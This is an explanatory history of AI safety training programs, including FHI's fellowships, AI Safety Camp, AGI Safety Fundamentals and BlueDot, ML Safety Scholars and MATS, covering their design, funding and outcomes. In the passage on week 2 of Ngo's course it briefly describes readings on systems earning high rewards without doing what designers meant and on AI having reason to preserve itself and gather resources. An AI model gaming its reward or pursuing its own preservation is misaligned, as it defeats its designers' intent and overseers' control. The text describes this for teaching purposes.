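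The Summer Research Fellowship lasted six weeks and gave fellows more say over their topic. It replaced a similar program that had taken 11 fellows in 2019 at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit that shared FHI's office. FHI ran its version remotely in 2020 and admitted 27 of roughly 300 applicants. Thirteen of them worked on AI governance, the study of the policies and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI. Only three worked on technical AI safety.

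FHI's *Summer Research Fellowship* describes the mentors as members of the Research Scholars Programme, but in 2020 they came from several organisations, including MIRI and OpenAI. Eighteen volunteers mentored 24 of the fellows, usually meeting each one weekly for 30 to 60 minutes. Including preparation, this took about seven hours per fellow over the summer. The organisers, Rose Hadshar and Eliana Lorch, had contacted at least ten more people who they thought would have mentored a fellow with the right topic. Finding someone for an hour a week was easier than they had expected, so the shortage of supervisors was partly a shortage of people who could give a whole summer to a beginner.

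Fellows rated the summer 8.6 out of 10 on average compared with what they would otherwise have done. But Hadshar and Lorch thought the fellowship had clearly done some good without clearly being an outstanding success, and they saw proportionally fewer obvious successes than after the smaller 2019 program. Fifteen fellows reported some difficulty with their mental health, which is unsurprising in the summer of 2020, but four said the fellowship had contributed. Two of these four blamed its open-ended commitments and unclear paths to success, much as some of the two-year scholars had complained about the lack of structure. FHI did not run the fellowship in 2021 and closed in 2024.

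### AI Safety Camp

Linda Linsefors, who had a doctorate in theoretical physics, had been studying AI safety online for about a year and was looking for people to do research with. At an effective altruism conference in London in November 2017, she made a rough plan to rent a venue and invite others in the same position. Several volunteers joined her, including Remmelt Ellen, who worked for Effective Altruism Netherlands, and Tom McGrath, a doctoral student in mathematics about to intern at FHI.

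The organisers planned to run a pilot for a dozen people in Gran Canaria in April 2018, followed by a full camp in July. But 32 people applied for the pilot, most of them good candidates, so the organisers booked an entire hostel and made the pilot the main event. This left them three months less to plan. They accepted 25 people, of whom 21 could come.

Unlike MIRI's summer program, the camp had no teachers. Participants suggested topics, discussed them in a series of calls and formed five teams around the most popular ones. The teams prepared online for about six weeks, dividing up the reading or drafting a research proposal, then worked together in Gran Canaria from 12 to 22 April. They presented their ideas on the fourth day and their results on the last full day, with sessions in between for resolving problems within a team. Two people who had mentored at CFAR's workshops were there to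 help anyone who was struggling.

The organisers designed the camp to take very little of senior researchers' time. They hoped each team would have an adviser who would spend a few hours helping to shape the question and a few more commenting on the draft. Questions therefore had to be fairly easy to make progress on, close to existing work and divisible among several people. The organisers knew this favoured small extensions of published research, but accepted it partly because they hoped the participants would later do riskier work.

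Even this much advice was hard to get, because many senior researchers were slow to answer emails. If the organisers waited until the teams had chosen their topics, the replies might come too late, but if they wrote earlier, they would be asking people who specialised in something else. In the end the teams had to find their own advisers.

The organisers' two main targets were at least three draft papers that other researchers considered promising, and at least three participants who found funding or a research post within a year. They reported reaching the second target in less than a month, helped by a grant from Paul Christiano to the team studying bounded rationality (how to reason well with limited time and computing power). They probably missed the first, since they later knew of only one paper from that camp. It examined how a learning system behaves when its environment can predict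 what it will do. The team began it in Gran Canaria, and it appeared in 2021 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences.

At least two participants changed their career plans towards AI safety, and eight others said they felt more motivated or more confident about research. The camp could change little for the rest, since many were already junior researchers or had made up their minds. Most of the organisers were exhausted and did not want to lead another camp soon, so some participants took over.

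The second camp took place in the Czech Republic from 4 to 14 October 2018, after seven weeks of preparation. On the feedback form, 21 participants rated the camp 4.8 out of 5 on average, but rated the preparation only 3.3 and the process of finding topics 3.2. They may have rated the camp highly partly because they had spent ten sociable days in the countryside, so the lower scores from the same enthusiastic people are more informative.

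In comments on what went wrong, one participant thought that many of the topics were interesting areas with no particular question to answer, and suggested requiring teams to write down a question before anyone joined. Another had expected more help from senior researchers after being told in the interview that there would be some. A third had to share a room with a teammate who had abandoned their project. But one team got useful, detailed comments from three advisers, and one participant was amazed at how much two people could do in barely seven days.

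The camp moved online with its fourth edition in 2020. Holton and Yagudin counted 32 participants in that edition, apparently excluding project leaders. The organisers commissioned Holton and Yagudin's evaluation from Arb Research, whose directors were camp alumni, but this hardly matters for a headcount. Going online also made the program longer. *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp* describes a later edition in which six teams worked for four months and presented their findings at a final online weekend.

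### Who could afford to take part?

| Program | Who chose the question | Supervision | Money for participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI internship | Intern and mentor, within the mentor's interests | A mentor, often a doctoral student | Basic living expenses in 2017 |
| FHI internship | Mainly FHI | FHI's researchers | Paid |
| FHI summer fellowship | The fellow | A volunteer mentor, about once a week | Stipend |
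| FHI Research Scholars Programme | The scholar | An adviser every fortnight; project supervisors if wanted | Two years' salary |
| AI Safety Camp | The team | Occasional outside advice | None, but attendance was free |

CHAI's first interns could expect the center to cover basic living expenses and help them find a room. That might be enough for a student with a free summer, but it would not replace the salary of someone with a family or a mortgage. CHAI later offered more for at least some roles, such as a policy internship advertised at $5,000 a month for 12 to 16 weeks (CHAI, 2024).

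Only the Research Scholars Programme paid enough, for long enough, to make leaving a career for it sensible. FHI's *Senior Research Scholar*, the job description for the round that opened in early 2019, lists a salary of £32,236 to £36,609 and offers help with visas. Scholars had to live in the UK, and about one applicant in 20 got in during the first two rounds.

These places were expensive to provide. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* records two grants in May 2020, totalling £1,298,023, for hiring future scholars. If the grants covered only the eight or so places FHI advertised that year, they came to about £160,000 per place, more than twice what a senior scholar would earn in two years. The money beyond salaries may have paid for overheads and support, or the grants may have been meant for more than one cohort.

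The first AI Safety Camp cost €11,572, or about €550 per participant. Donors covered most of that, and the organisers worked for free and paid for some items themselves. Someone with a full-time job could take part by using ten days of holiday and giving up some evenings beforehand; the original plan assumed five to ten hours a week. The organisers also set aside money to help people on low incomes with travel, but nobody received a wage. Years later, *Funding case AI Safety Camp* still included a minimal budget option with $56,000 for two organisers' salaries and nothing for participants. The online camps removed the cost of travel but required months of unpaid work.

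People also used one program to get into another. By the organisers' count, which Holton and Yagudin quote, four camp alumni had become research scholars at FHI, and alumni had also become interns at FHI (two), CHAI (two) and MIRI (one). Hubinger wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization* with four others, including van Merwijk, one of FHI's first scholars; Joar Skalse, who had been at the camp in Gran Canaria; and MIRI's Scott Garrabrant.

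## How did reading-group courses become the usual first step?

In 2020 most newcomers still learned the subject alone from papers and blog posts, because neither CHAI's internship nor AI Safety Camp taught beginners the background. AGI Safety Fundamentals, a free part-time course of weekly readings and discussions, began in January 2021 with ten participants and gave newcomers a common introduction. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that could do most of the intellectual work people can.) By the spring of 2022, student groups were running the course at at least nine universities, and MATS was using it to describe what applicants should already know.

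### From a discussion group to a course

Cambridge, in England, already had a group that met to discuss a paper or blog post. It was the city's only regular AI safety activity, so everyone interested went to it. Regulars had large gaps in their knowledge, newcomers felt out of their depth and left, and people who knew the field well learned little. In November 2020 Dewi Erwan of EA Cambridge, the local branch of the effective altruism movement, discussed these problems with Richard Ngo, a former research engineer at DeepMind. Ngo offered to put together a curriculum covering the main ideas in order.

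They first tried it on ten organisers of local AI safety groups around the world. Ngo and Evan Hubinger each led five of them through seven weekly discussions to prepare them to lead their own groups. When EA Cambridge opened a summer round to the public, Erwan expected about 50 applications and received about 260. Lockdowns may have raised the number. The organisers accepted 168 people, with 28 facilitators to lead the discussions. Among those who answered a survey at the end, the median age was 24 and 82% were men.

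An earlier project, RAISE, had tried to build an online course in AI safety and failed. In November 2021, its organiser compared it with Ngo's course and concluded that money and senior staff explained little of the difference in outcome. RAISE had tried to write its own teaching material, while Ngo mostly chose existing texts.

### One week of the course

In the version Ngo prepared for January 2022, week 2 covered how an AI system might develop goals that its makers did not want. Participants first read four texts, which Ngo estimated would take just under two hours. One was a collection of cases in which systems had earned high rewards on simple tasks without doing what their designers meant. It illustrated outer alignment, the problem of specifying a reward that captures what one wants. The introduction to *Risks from Learned Optimization* covered inner alignment, the problem of getting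 the system to adopt the goal that the reward expresses. The other two texts were Bostrom's argument that almost any goal would give a powerful AI reason to preserve itself and gather resources, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's reasons for expecting people to build goal-directed systems.

They then picked one of two exercises, usually a longer question to think about. The exercises had been the least popular part of the summer round, with an average rating of 5.7 out of 10. Many people skipped them because facilitators never brought them up.

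After that, four to six people with similar backgrounds met their facilitator on a video call for 90 minutes. The facilitator had a guide with prompts for each session but did not lecture. Some facilitators asked everyone to spend the first ten minutes writing questions and then vote on which to discuss. Others had participants take turns summarising the readings and chairing the discussion.

The other weeks followed the same pattern. The first half of the course covered reasons to worry about AGI, and the second half mostly covered proposed technical solutions, with a week on governance at the end. People who were new to machine learning could attend an introductory lecture beforehand.

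Participants then had several weeks for a project of their choice, which they presented at a final session. Ngo wanted them to take a step towards contributing to the field after weeks of discussing other people's ideas. In the summer of 2021, the project was optional and took about ten hours. Many participants wanted more time or more help, and one said a 15-minute conversation about the scope of an idea would have made an immense difference.

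### Growing without senior researchers

A facilitator needed much less expertise than a research supervisor, because they only had to know the readings and keep a conversation useful. The organisers roughly classed 11 of the 28 summer facilitators as having an undergraduate's knowledge of computer science and 13 as having machine learning skills but no PhD. Those who answered a survey had, on average, read only 68% of the core texts before the program began. EA Cambridge offered facilitators an hour's training, in which they practised handling a difficult discussion. Ngo could improve every group's course by revising the reading list, and a researcher could reach people from all the groups by giving an evening talk.

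The facilitators were volunteers at first. For the round that began in January 2022, EA Cambridge offered them £800 each, according to *Contribute by facilitating the AGI Safety Fundamentals Programme*. The course had got round the shortage of senior researchers, but good facilitators were still hard to find. BlueDot Impact, the nonprofit that took over the course, recalls messaging its contacts at the last minute in 2022 to find more, and calls the shortage of facilitators a significant barrier to growth. It later hired Teaching Fellows, who work at least half-time and lead five to ten courses each.

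BlueDot began in Cambridge in August 2022 and later moved to London, according to BlueDot Impact's *Who we are*. Its founders had run the earlier AI safety courses and a similar course on alternatives to animal protein. *Announcing BlueDot Impact* says that they wanted an organisation that could focus entirely on courses, and that they were working with teaching experts to make the discussions more engaging.

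### University groups

The public curriculum also let people run the course without asking Cambridge for a place. A student who wanted to start an AI safety club needed only a room, a few interested people and someone willing to lead the discussion. *AI safety university groups* lists nine groups that ran the alignment course in one semester of 2022: Oxford, Cambridge, Georgia Tech, Virginia, Northwestern, Mila (an AI institute in Montreal), MIT, Harvard and Stanford. One organiser estimated that about 30 university groups had substantial AI safety activities by November of that year.

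The AI safety groups at Harvard and MIT grew especially fast. About 15 students from the two universities had been meeting weekly to read papers. According to *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, in three months they built two large student organisations and ran an introductory course with over 230 applicants and about 130 participants in 13 groups.

*AGISF adaptation for in-person groups* describes a changed format of eight two-hour meetings in which participants did all the reading in the room. This left less time for discussion, but the discussion no longer depended on people reading beforehand. MIT's students have kept this approach, and their course still requires no work outside the weekly meetings, according to MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026).

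BlueDot encourages other organisers to run versions of its courses as long as they market them under their own name. Its materials for training facilitators are also online, though it does not train other groups' facilitators itself (*Running versions of BlueDot Impact's courses*, 2026). In November 2026, for example, a Montreal group started a five-week course for 10 to 12 people using BlueDot's readings.

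Erwan compared AI safety in 2021 to a version of physics that had enthusiasts but no degree courses. The comparison is less accurate now. In autumn 2026, the computer scientist Boaz Barak taught *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2026) at Harvard. Attendance was compulsory, and students had to submit a homework assignment before they could be considered for a place.

### A standard for later programs

Once many applicants had read the same texts, research programs could assume that knowledge and spend their mentors' time on something else. *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (2022), the call for MATS's second round, described an ideal applicant as having an understanding of alignment research equivalent to completing AGI Safety Fundamentals, along with research experience and strong motivation. Because the standard was equivalent knowledge, people who had read the material on their own could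 apply on the same terms.

Ninell, who ran a summer reading group in Berkeley, called Ngo's course the one resource that probably everyone would recommend to a beginner. BlueDot Impact now says its *Technical AI Safety* course should make someone a strong candidate for programs including MATS, Astra, LASR, ERA, ARENA and SPAR, and that it will introduce promising participants to the people who run fellowships.

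### Shorter courses for more kinds of people

| Course | Reading and discussion | Project | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, summer 2021 | 7 weeks, about 3.5 hours a week | Optional, about 10 hours over 4 weeks | Introduce possible researchers to the field |
| BlueDot's courses, early 2024 | 8 weeks, 4–5 hours a week | 4 weeks, at least 5 hours a week | Teach the field and begin contributing to it |
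| AGI Strategy, 2026 | 25 hours in 5 days or 5 weeks | None; participants write an action plan | Help people from any background choose where to contribute |
| Technical AI Safety, 2026 | 30 hours in 6 days or 6 weeks | A separate 30-hour Project Sprint | Prepare technical people for fellowships and jobs |

The total time for a first course has hardly changed since 2021. The 2021 course ran for seven weeks at three and a half hours a week, or 24.5 hours in total, which is almost exactly the length of AGI Strategy. Participants can now finish AGI Strategy in a working week, at five hours a day. Taking both 2026 courses and the Project Sprint requires 85 hours. BlueDot Impact's *Am I the right fit for BlueDot's courses* describes a longer course offered between the 2021 and 2026 versions, which combined reading and a project over 12 weeks.

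The courses' purpose has changed more. BlueDot Impact decided to replace its courses after OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, a model whose results in coding, mathematics and reasoning surprised even experts. BlueDot's staff interviewed more than 50 people in the field and organised the new courses around defence in depth, which means using several independent safeguards so that others remain if one fails. The five layers were preventing the training of dangerous systems, detecting dangerous abilities, constraining what systems do, withstanding attacks and adapting society to AGI. BlueDot wrote that it needed "an entire defensive workforce, not a handful of AI safety researchers". The work called for treaty negotiators, security specialists and economists as well as alignment researchers.

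In 2021, participants spent two of the seven discussion weeks on ways to train systems with human feedback or by breaking hard tasks into easier ones, and part of another on MIRI's mathematics. The AGI Strategy course covers the race between companies, what drives progress in AI, the main ways AI could lead to disaster and the plans for avoiding it. AI Safety Montréal's page *AGI Strategy course* lists many of the readings, most of them from 2025 or 2026. Of those, only Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* was also among Ngo's core readings in late 2021.

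### What the 2022 participants did next

BlueDot Impact published an evaluation of its 2022 alignment course in May 2024. The course received 450 applications, offered places to 342 people and cost roughly £440 per student. BlueDot estimated from CVs and application forms that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety. It later checked each person's LinkedIn profile, website and blog posts for signs of such work, and ran a survey in January 2024. It counted 123 people now working roughly full-time on AI safety, or 36% of those offered a place (BlueDot gives 37%).

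Of the 105 additional people, 85 already wanted to enter the field when they applied. BlueDot thinks the course helped them find good roles sooner. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plan. BlueDot compared their applications with their later work and survey answers, and judged that most of them would not have been working in AI safety without the course. BlueDot then counts all 20 in its conclusion, but the evidence as described supports only "most", which would be about one in 20 of the people offered a place.

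The evaluation had no comparison group, and the people making the judgement worked for the organisation being evaluated. Jobs in AI safety also became much more common after 2022, and anyone who applies for a course on alignment has some interest in it, whatever they write about their career plans. BlueDot could not easily check whether regular attenders did better than people who stopped coming, because in 2022 it did not reliably know who attended each session.

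Still, the course was cheap, at £440 for each of 342 people. The total was about £150,000, roughly what Open Philanthropy's 2020 grants provided for a single place on FHI's Research Scholars Programme. If the course changed only ten careers, it cost about £15,000 per career changed.

The 2021 round offers weaker evidence. On average, survey respondents estimated that their chance of a career in AI safety had risen from 58% before the course to 68% after it. But they gave both estimates at the end of the course, and only 83 of the 168 participants completed the survey.

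### Paying students to learn machine learning

In 2022 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, tried a much more demanding introduction called ML Safety Scholars. It was a remote summer program, mainly for undergraduates, that paid a $4,500 stipend. Thomas Woodside, who had written the scheduling algorithm for Cambridge's 2021 reading groups, was the project manager.

Students spent two weeks on basic machine learning and three on deep learning, using public lectures from MIT, Michigan and elsewhere. They then spent three weeks on safety, with lectures by Dan Hendrycks, the center's director. They wrote code, summarized research papers and identified a strength and a weakness in each paper. Teaching assistants marked the work and held office hours around the clock. An optional project took up the rest of the program, which ran for ten weeks instead of the planned nine. Students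 who skipped the project received $500 less.

Over 450 people applied and just over 100 got in, but only 63 graduated. Many of the 41 who dropped out had assumed the advertised 30 to 40 hours a week was an exaggeration. Staff suspected 19 students of plagiarism, which Woodside attributed partly to the stipend and partly to strict deadlines. He still thought the stipend was worthwhile, since most graduates said they could not or would not have taken part without it. Discussions worked less well than in Cambridge's small groups. There were too few assistants to lead them all, and some students sat in online breakout rooms with their cameras off.

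The program gave undergraduates practical skills that a reading group could not, but its stipend alone was several times BlueDot's total cost per student. The center did not repeat the program in 2023.

### Do readings teach opinions instead of research?

Someone can finish a reading-group course able to explain inner alignment but not knowing how to run an experiment. They may also have picked up the organisers' opinions along with the facts. In 2021 some participants found the readings too philosophical, and one thought part of the governance material repeated intuitions and open questions without conveying much knowledge. By the end of that round, 42% of survey respondents were more worried about AI than before and 5% were less worried. This could be because they had understood good arguments or because they had heard mainly one side.

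Ngo acted on the complaint about one-sidedness. A participant from the first round pointed out that the revised readings for week 2 assumed AGI would have large-scale goals, and said they had realised this wasn't logically necessary only because of an earlier reading. Ngo agreed and replaced one of the texts with Carlsmith's. Woodside said he would include more counterarguments if he ran ML Safety Scholars again. BlueDot's current strategy course has a section on objections, and the Montreal reading list includes two critiques of the main plan it presents.

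The lack of research practice is harder to fix with a better reading list. The MATS organisers wrote in their 2022 call that a reading curriculum alone was worse for many people than working one-to-one with a mentor. The Harvard and MIT organisers admitted that they had focused too much on introductory courses and too little on machine learning engineering and advanced reading groups.

Erwan replied that the course was only one part of what newcomers needed. In his write-up of the 2021 round, he listed engineering training and mentored projects among the things the field still lacked. The final project was meant to start people on research, but many never finished one. Jones (2024) reports in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* that half the participants in BlueDot's June 2024 course completed a project, up from 36% in March, and that BlueDot rated 56% of the submitted projects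 as high-quality. If each participant who completed a project submitted only one, a little over a quarter of all participants produced work that BlueDot rated as high-quality.

BlueDot Impact has since made the project a separate course, the Project Sprint, which it recommends taking after Technical AI Safety. Participants spend 30 hours on a piece of research or engineering and meet an expert every week.

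## How did research under a mentor become the main route in, from 2021 to 2023?

In late 2021, newcomers who had finished AGI Safety Fundamentals still had few places to practise research under supervision. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a university group that studies threats to human survival, started the ML (machine learning) Alignment Theory Scholars program (MATS) to place them under established researchers. The program grew from five scholars in its first round to 60 in its fourth, in the summer of 2023.

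### One mentor and a dozen blog posts

SERI had run a summer research fellowship before MATS. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2021) records $210,000 for the fellowship's stipends. Good Ventures is a foundation that funds grants Open Philanthropy recommends, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is a nonprofit that handles money and logistics for university groups. MATS was also funded through BERI at first, with three Open Philanthropy grants totaling $195,000.

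The organisers asked the leaders of Cambridge's reading groups which participants had stood out, and interviewed those participants. The people they chose started a six-week paid trial at ten hours a week, with Evan Hubinger as the only mentor. They worked through his reading list, then each took a research post from a selection he had made, explained it more clearly and extended it. The results appeared on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum in December 2021. Hubinger used them to decide who would continue, and the organisers also invited readers to vote and comment. Researchers Hubinger knew could offer to mentor an author whose post they liked.

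This was a practical entrance test because reading a post took Hubinger far less time than supervising its author would. It probably measured understanding and clear writing better than originality, since the central idea came from someone else.

Scholars who passed had two months to work on a problem from Hubinger's list, alone or in a team. The organisers used "alignment theory" to mean reasoning about alignment from first principles, without running experiments.

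The organisers expected 10 to 15 posts from the trial, while Ryan Kidd, one of the first scholars, remembered a pilot of five people. Both numbers could be right if the trial eliminated more than half of the participants. Kidd came from a physics doctorate in Brisbane, where he had done a little AI safety research on the side and noticed how hard it was for new researchers to enter the field. After the pilot, he joined the leadership and the original leaders left.

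### Summer 2022

The second round was the first at full scale. *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* sets out three phases:

| Phase | Dates | What scholars did | Grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 6 June to 1 July | Read and discussed one research agenda online, about 10 hours a week | None until the end of the next phase |
| Research sprint | 4 to 15 July | Worked with a mentor for two weeks to test whether they suited each other | $6,000 for the first two phases |
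| Berkeley | 25 July to 16 September | Did research full-time | $16,000 |

The call for applications listed six mentors and a six-week online part. MATS now reports seven mentors, from organisations including OpenAI, MIRI and the Alignment Research Center, along with 31 scholars and a five-week online part.

Scholars took on the commitment in steps. Someone with a job could do the reading in the evenings and take time off only for the sprint. The Berkeley phase then began only ten days after the sprint ended. Admissions were also rushed. The organisers extended the deadline to 22 May and planned to send results on the 27th, but at least one applicant was still waiting after that date, and the reading was due to start on 6 June.

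Participants in the Berkeley phase of MATS received $8,000 a month in grants and had few expenses, because MATS also paid for their housing and office space. MATS's current stipend is considerably lower.

### Why the organisers built it this way

The call explained the program's design and who it was for. The organisers believed that alignment research had no settled approach and that several agendas might turn out to be useful, so they wanted to back many at once in case some failed. Each mentor ran a separate stream, and MATS did not have to decide which mentor was right.

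Within a stream, though, scholars had much less freedom. The organisers thought scholars could be useful as research assistants while learning one-to-one from a mentor, and generally preferred them to work on the mentor's agenda rather than their own for the first few months. The variety of research therefore depended on the choice of mentors, and the 31 scholars under seven mentors started with about seven agendas between them. The organisers hoped that scholars would later develop original agendas and become mentors themselves.

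The organisers considered mentors' time the scarcest resource, which explains most of the admissions process. Each mentor wrote questions to identify people they would be happy to supervise. Applicants could apply to several mentors but had to answer each one's questions. The organisers wrote that they would "rather risk rejecting a strong participant than admitting a weak participant". They also let mentors leave whenever they wanted and offered to rearrange the program around them.

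The preference for rejecting people makes sense if good applicants outnumber places, because a mentor who wrongly rejects one good applicant can give the place to another. A weak scholar takes up at least as much of a mentor's time as a strong one. In later rounds this was usually one or two hours a week, or 8 to 16 hours over eight weeks. The rule works less well when a mentor has few applicants to choose from. In summer 2023 one mentor found no application good enough and took nobody, so MATS did not use that mentor's hours.

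Some of the questions were very hard. In the following round, applicants to the stream run by Nate Soares and Vivek Hebbar had to attempt either a group of three problems or a single problem whose first part was to solve alignment under some simplifying assumptions. MATS warned applicants to leave plenty of time and advised that one strong application might be worth more than several moderate ones.

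The organisers also believed that mundane obstacles kept many people who could do alignment research from doing it. These people knew no mentors, had no peers to discuss ideas with, lacked money, or could not take the risk. MATS could help with each of these through introductions, shared houses and offices, and a grant. Promising scholars might also receive further funding, which reduced the risk a little more.

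The hard questions are difficult to reconcile with this belief. Answering them takes days of unpaid work and is easier for people who already have the right connections, so the test screens out some of the people the grants and housing were supposed to help. In *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023) accepted that the process discouraged some promising candidates. They defended it because they expected most of the program's value to come from a few exceptional scholars, whom an easier test might not identify.

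Their survey gives some support to the idea of mundane barriers. When asked what they might have done that summer without MATS, 50% of scholars mentioned independent research, 46% studying on their own and 41% a job at a technology company (they could give more than one answer). Many, then, were already trying to get into the field and would have continued alone. But the survey reached only people who were able to pass the test and attend, so it doesn't measure how many others the barriers kept out.

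### More mentors and more scholars

For the winter of 2022–23, MATS advertised 17 mentors, including Richard Ngo and Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of neural networks. It had also begun to let outstanding applicants propose their own research instead of joining a mentor's stream, and very promising ones with other commitments attend for 20 hours a week. The organisers expected some scholars to become independent researchers afterwards and suggested the Long-Term Future Fund and the FTX Future Fund as sources of funding. Applications closed on 24 October, and FTX collapsed the next month.

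In summer 2023, 461 people applied and mentors accepted 69 (15%) for the training phase. Acceptance rates ranged from 0% to 31% across mentors. Two mentors made a second cut after training, and 60 scholars went on to the research phase, 50 in person and 10 remotely. About a quarter had a PhD or were studying for one.

Ten of the 15 mentors had taken part the previous winter. MATS was short of money that summer, so it could not give every mentor as many scholars as they wanted. It allocated places one at a time, based on where it judged the next scholar would do the most good. An experienced mentor might get four scholars before a less experienced one got any, but a new mentor might get a first scholar before an experienced one got an eighth.

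MATS gave mentors a lot of control over the training phase. All scholars were supposed to take Alignment 201, a more advanced reading-group course, in four sessions with a teaching assistant. About a quarter attended none of the sessions, and only 15% attended all four. Many mentors had set their own reading, and some had told their scholars not to prioritize the course.

Supervision varied just as much. About a quarter of scholars said they had complete control over the direction of their research, another quarter chose from a list or received an assigned project, and the rest were in between. Half had mentors who discussed only the broad outline of a project, and the other half had mentors who got more involved in the details. For the next round, MATS added notes on personal fit to its descriptions of mentors.

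MATS scholars rated their mentors 8.0 out of 10 on average, and 61% said at least half the program's value came from the mentor. Many of the others gave most of the credit to their fellow scholars and the researchers they met in Berkeley. One scholar attributed 90% of the value to talking through research with the mentor and having small misconceptions corrected. Another attributed 10% of the value to the mentor, who raised ideas and objections the scholar would not have thought of.

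MATS accepted only 15% of applicants, but Rocket and colleagues concluded that it should have been more selective. They thought some scholars were unlikely to produce work worth the mentors' time, and that a better application process would have identified them. For the next round, they hired an outside company to test the programming skills of applicants to the more experimental streams.

### Help that mentors could not give

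MATS mentors helped decide whether scholars could stay on, and might later advise grantmakers. Some scholars therefore had a reason to hide their difficulties from their mentor, the person best placed to solve them. By 2023 MATS employed five coaches, who helped scholars with planning, motivation, careers and dealing with their mentors. The coaches did not share what they heard with anyone who evaluated scholars.

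Forty-nine of the 60 scholars used the coaches at least once, for an average of 3.4 hours over the summer, and ten people used half of the total time. MATS asked those who had used the service how large a grant they would have accepted instead. The average answer was $3,705, but one person said $40,000 and confirmed that this was not a typo. The median was $750, which suggests that coaching was very valuable to a few people and modestly helpful to most.

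The coaching replaced only part of what a mentor does. The coaches did not debug code, for example, and MATS listed technical help among the things it wanted to add. Only 15% of users thought a mentor with enough time could have provided nearly all of the help they got from the coaches, and 35% thought a mentor could have provided little or none of it. One drawback of strict confidentiality was that mentors could not learn from the coaches how their scholars were getting on. For the winter of 2023–24, MATS planned to have the coaches help most mentors manage their scholars' research.

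### Four more months in London

Eight weeks is a short time to start a research project and finish a paper. At the end of the 2023 research phase, 75% of scholars still saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment. MATS responded by offering an extension, in which selected scholars continued the same research with less supervision. Open Philanthropy gave $457,380 to Conjecture, a London company working on alignment, to provide office space and operations support for scholars who had started in Berkeley.

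The autumn 2023 extension lasted about four months. Thirty-three scholars applied and 25 got in. Sixteen worked at the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office that Kidd had helped found. Two stayed in Berkeley and seven worked remotely. MATS expected most of them to write their first publication.

The decision depended mainly on the mentor's recommendation, a written research plan and whether the scholar had already secured a grant elsewhere. The plan had to describe a danger from AI, explain how the scholar's research would reduce it and set out a feasible project. Scholars lost the most marks on the first two parts, which suggests that many were better at planning experiments than at explaining why they mattered. But some had put little effort into the plan because they were not applying for the extension, already had funding or had a mentor who told them to get on with the research.

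MATS treated an outside grant as evidence that a scholar's research was good. That is reasonable, but it gave a few grantmakers influence over scholars' progress as well as their income. Scholars usually applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, and one of its grantmakers ran a workshop for them on how the fund made decisions.

### Who paid for the growth

Open Philanthropy gave $1,008,127 for the second cohort, or about $32,500 per scholar, which was five times what it had given for the first. The third cohort received over three times as much as the second. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2022) records $2,047,268 for it in November 2022, and Open Philanthropy lists a further $1,538,000 to AI Safety Support, a nonprofit that also helped run the program. Another $2,641,368 followed a year later, according to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2023).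 Including the London grant, Open Philanthropy had committed at least $7.9 million to MATS by the end of 2023.

These grants did not cover all of MATS's costs. SERI had no money of its own for stipends, and the Long-Term Future Fund paid them in the winter of 2022–23. MATS was then funded by two of the field's main funders, and its graduates were applying to the same two for their next year's income.

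Some people thought programs like this were making the field grow too fast. *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (Kidd, 2023) lists three complaints: aspiring researchers would outnumber jobs or training places, some trainees would end up making AI more powerful, and newcomers with naive or overly deferential views would lower the standard of thinking. Kidd called these concerns real and important.

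Strict admissions help with the third complaint and somewhat with the first. They do little about the second, because companies building more powerful AI want the same talented engineers. But programs also draw some people away from that work. One scholar told MATS that without the program they would have been supporting research to make AI more capable.

*AI safety undervalues founders*, a later essay, is more critical of the worry about dilution. It describes an influential 2022 memo against "mass movement building" and points out that the leading AI companies then grew two- to threefold a year, apparently without worrying about dilution. A safety field that grew slowly to protect its standards would therefore have shrunk relative to the industry it was trying to make safe, though the companies' growth doesn't show that dilution is harmless.

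### Two programs that looked for new ideas

If nobody knows how to solve alignment, the methods of existing researchers may be the wrong ones to teach newcomers. Two other programs in the summer of 2022 took this concern more seriously than MATS did. Conjecture's Refine tried to produce researchers with entirely new agendas, and PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) brought in people from other sciences.

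| | MATS, summer 2022 | Refine | PIBBSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 31 | 5 | 20 |
| Mentors | 7 | 1 | 14 |
| Wanted | People who suited a particular mentor | Resourceful people with unusual ideas | Researchers from fields such as biology, neuroscience and philosophy |
| Who proposed the topic | Usually the mentor | The participant | Usually the mentor |
| Length | About 6 weeks online, then 8 weeks in Berkeley | 3 months in person | 12 weeks, after a 6-week reading group |
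| Pay | $22,000 in all, plus expenses | Stipend, travel and housing | $3,000 a month, plus help with travel and housing |

Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) describes MATS as an accelerated PhD. Its author, who ran Refine, argued that students who learn the field from an established researcher also absorb that researcher's view of what the problem is, and then find it hard to explore very different ideas. Many newcomers also believed, wrongly in the author's opinion, that they had to read all the earlier work or master advanced mathematics before contributing. Those who started alone could get hardly any feedback.

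Refine's solution was a "generalist mentor", someone who could find the strengths and weaknesses of almost any approach without having one to promote. This also saved time for established researchers, five of whom agreed to look at some of the work at the end. Participants spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how to know anything about systems that do not exist yet. For the next ten weeks, each participant repeatedly explored an idea and discussed its assumptions and flaws with the mentor. If the idea led nowhere, they wrote it up and started on another. If it looked promising, they spent the next round on the questions it had raised.

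Refine's only cohort included Linda Linsefors of AI Safety Camp. In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), the organiser scored the result 0 out of 5 against the original aim. Two participants had their own lines of research, but these were not radically different from existing ones. Of the other three, one was still developing an agenda, one had found something useful to do in field-building, and one wanted to study more first. All five said they would highly recommend the program, and together they had published about 25 posts.

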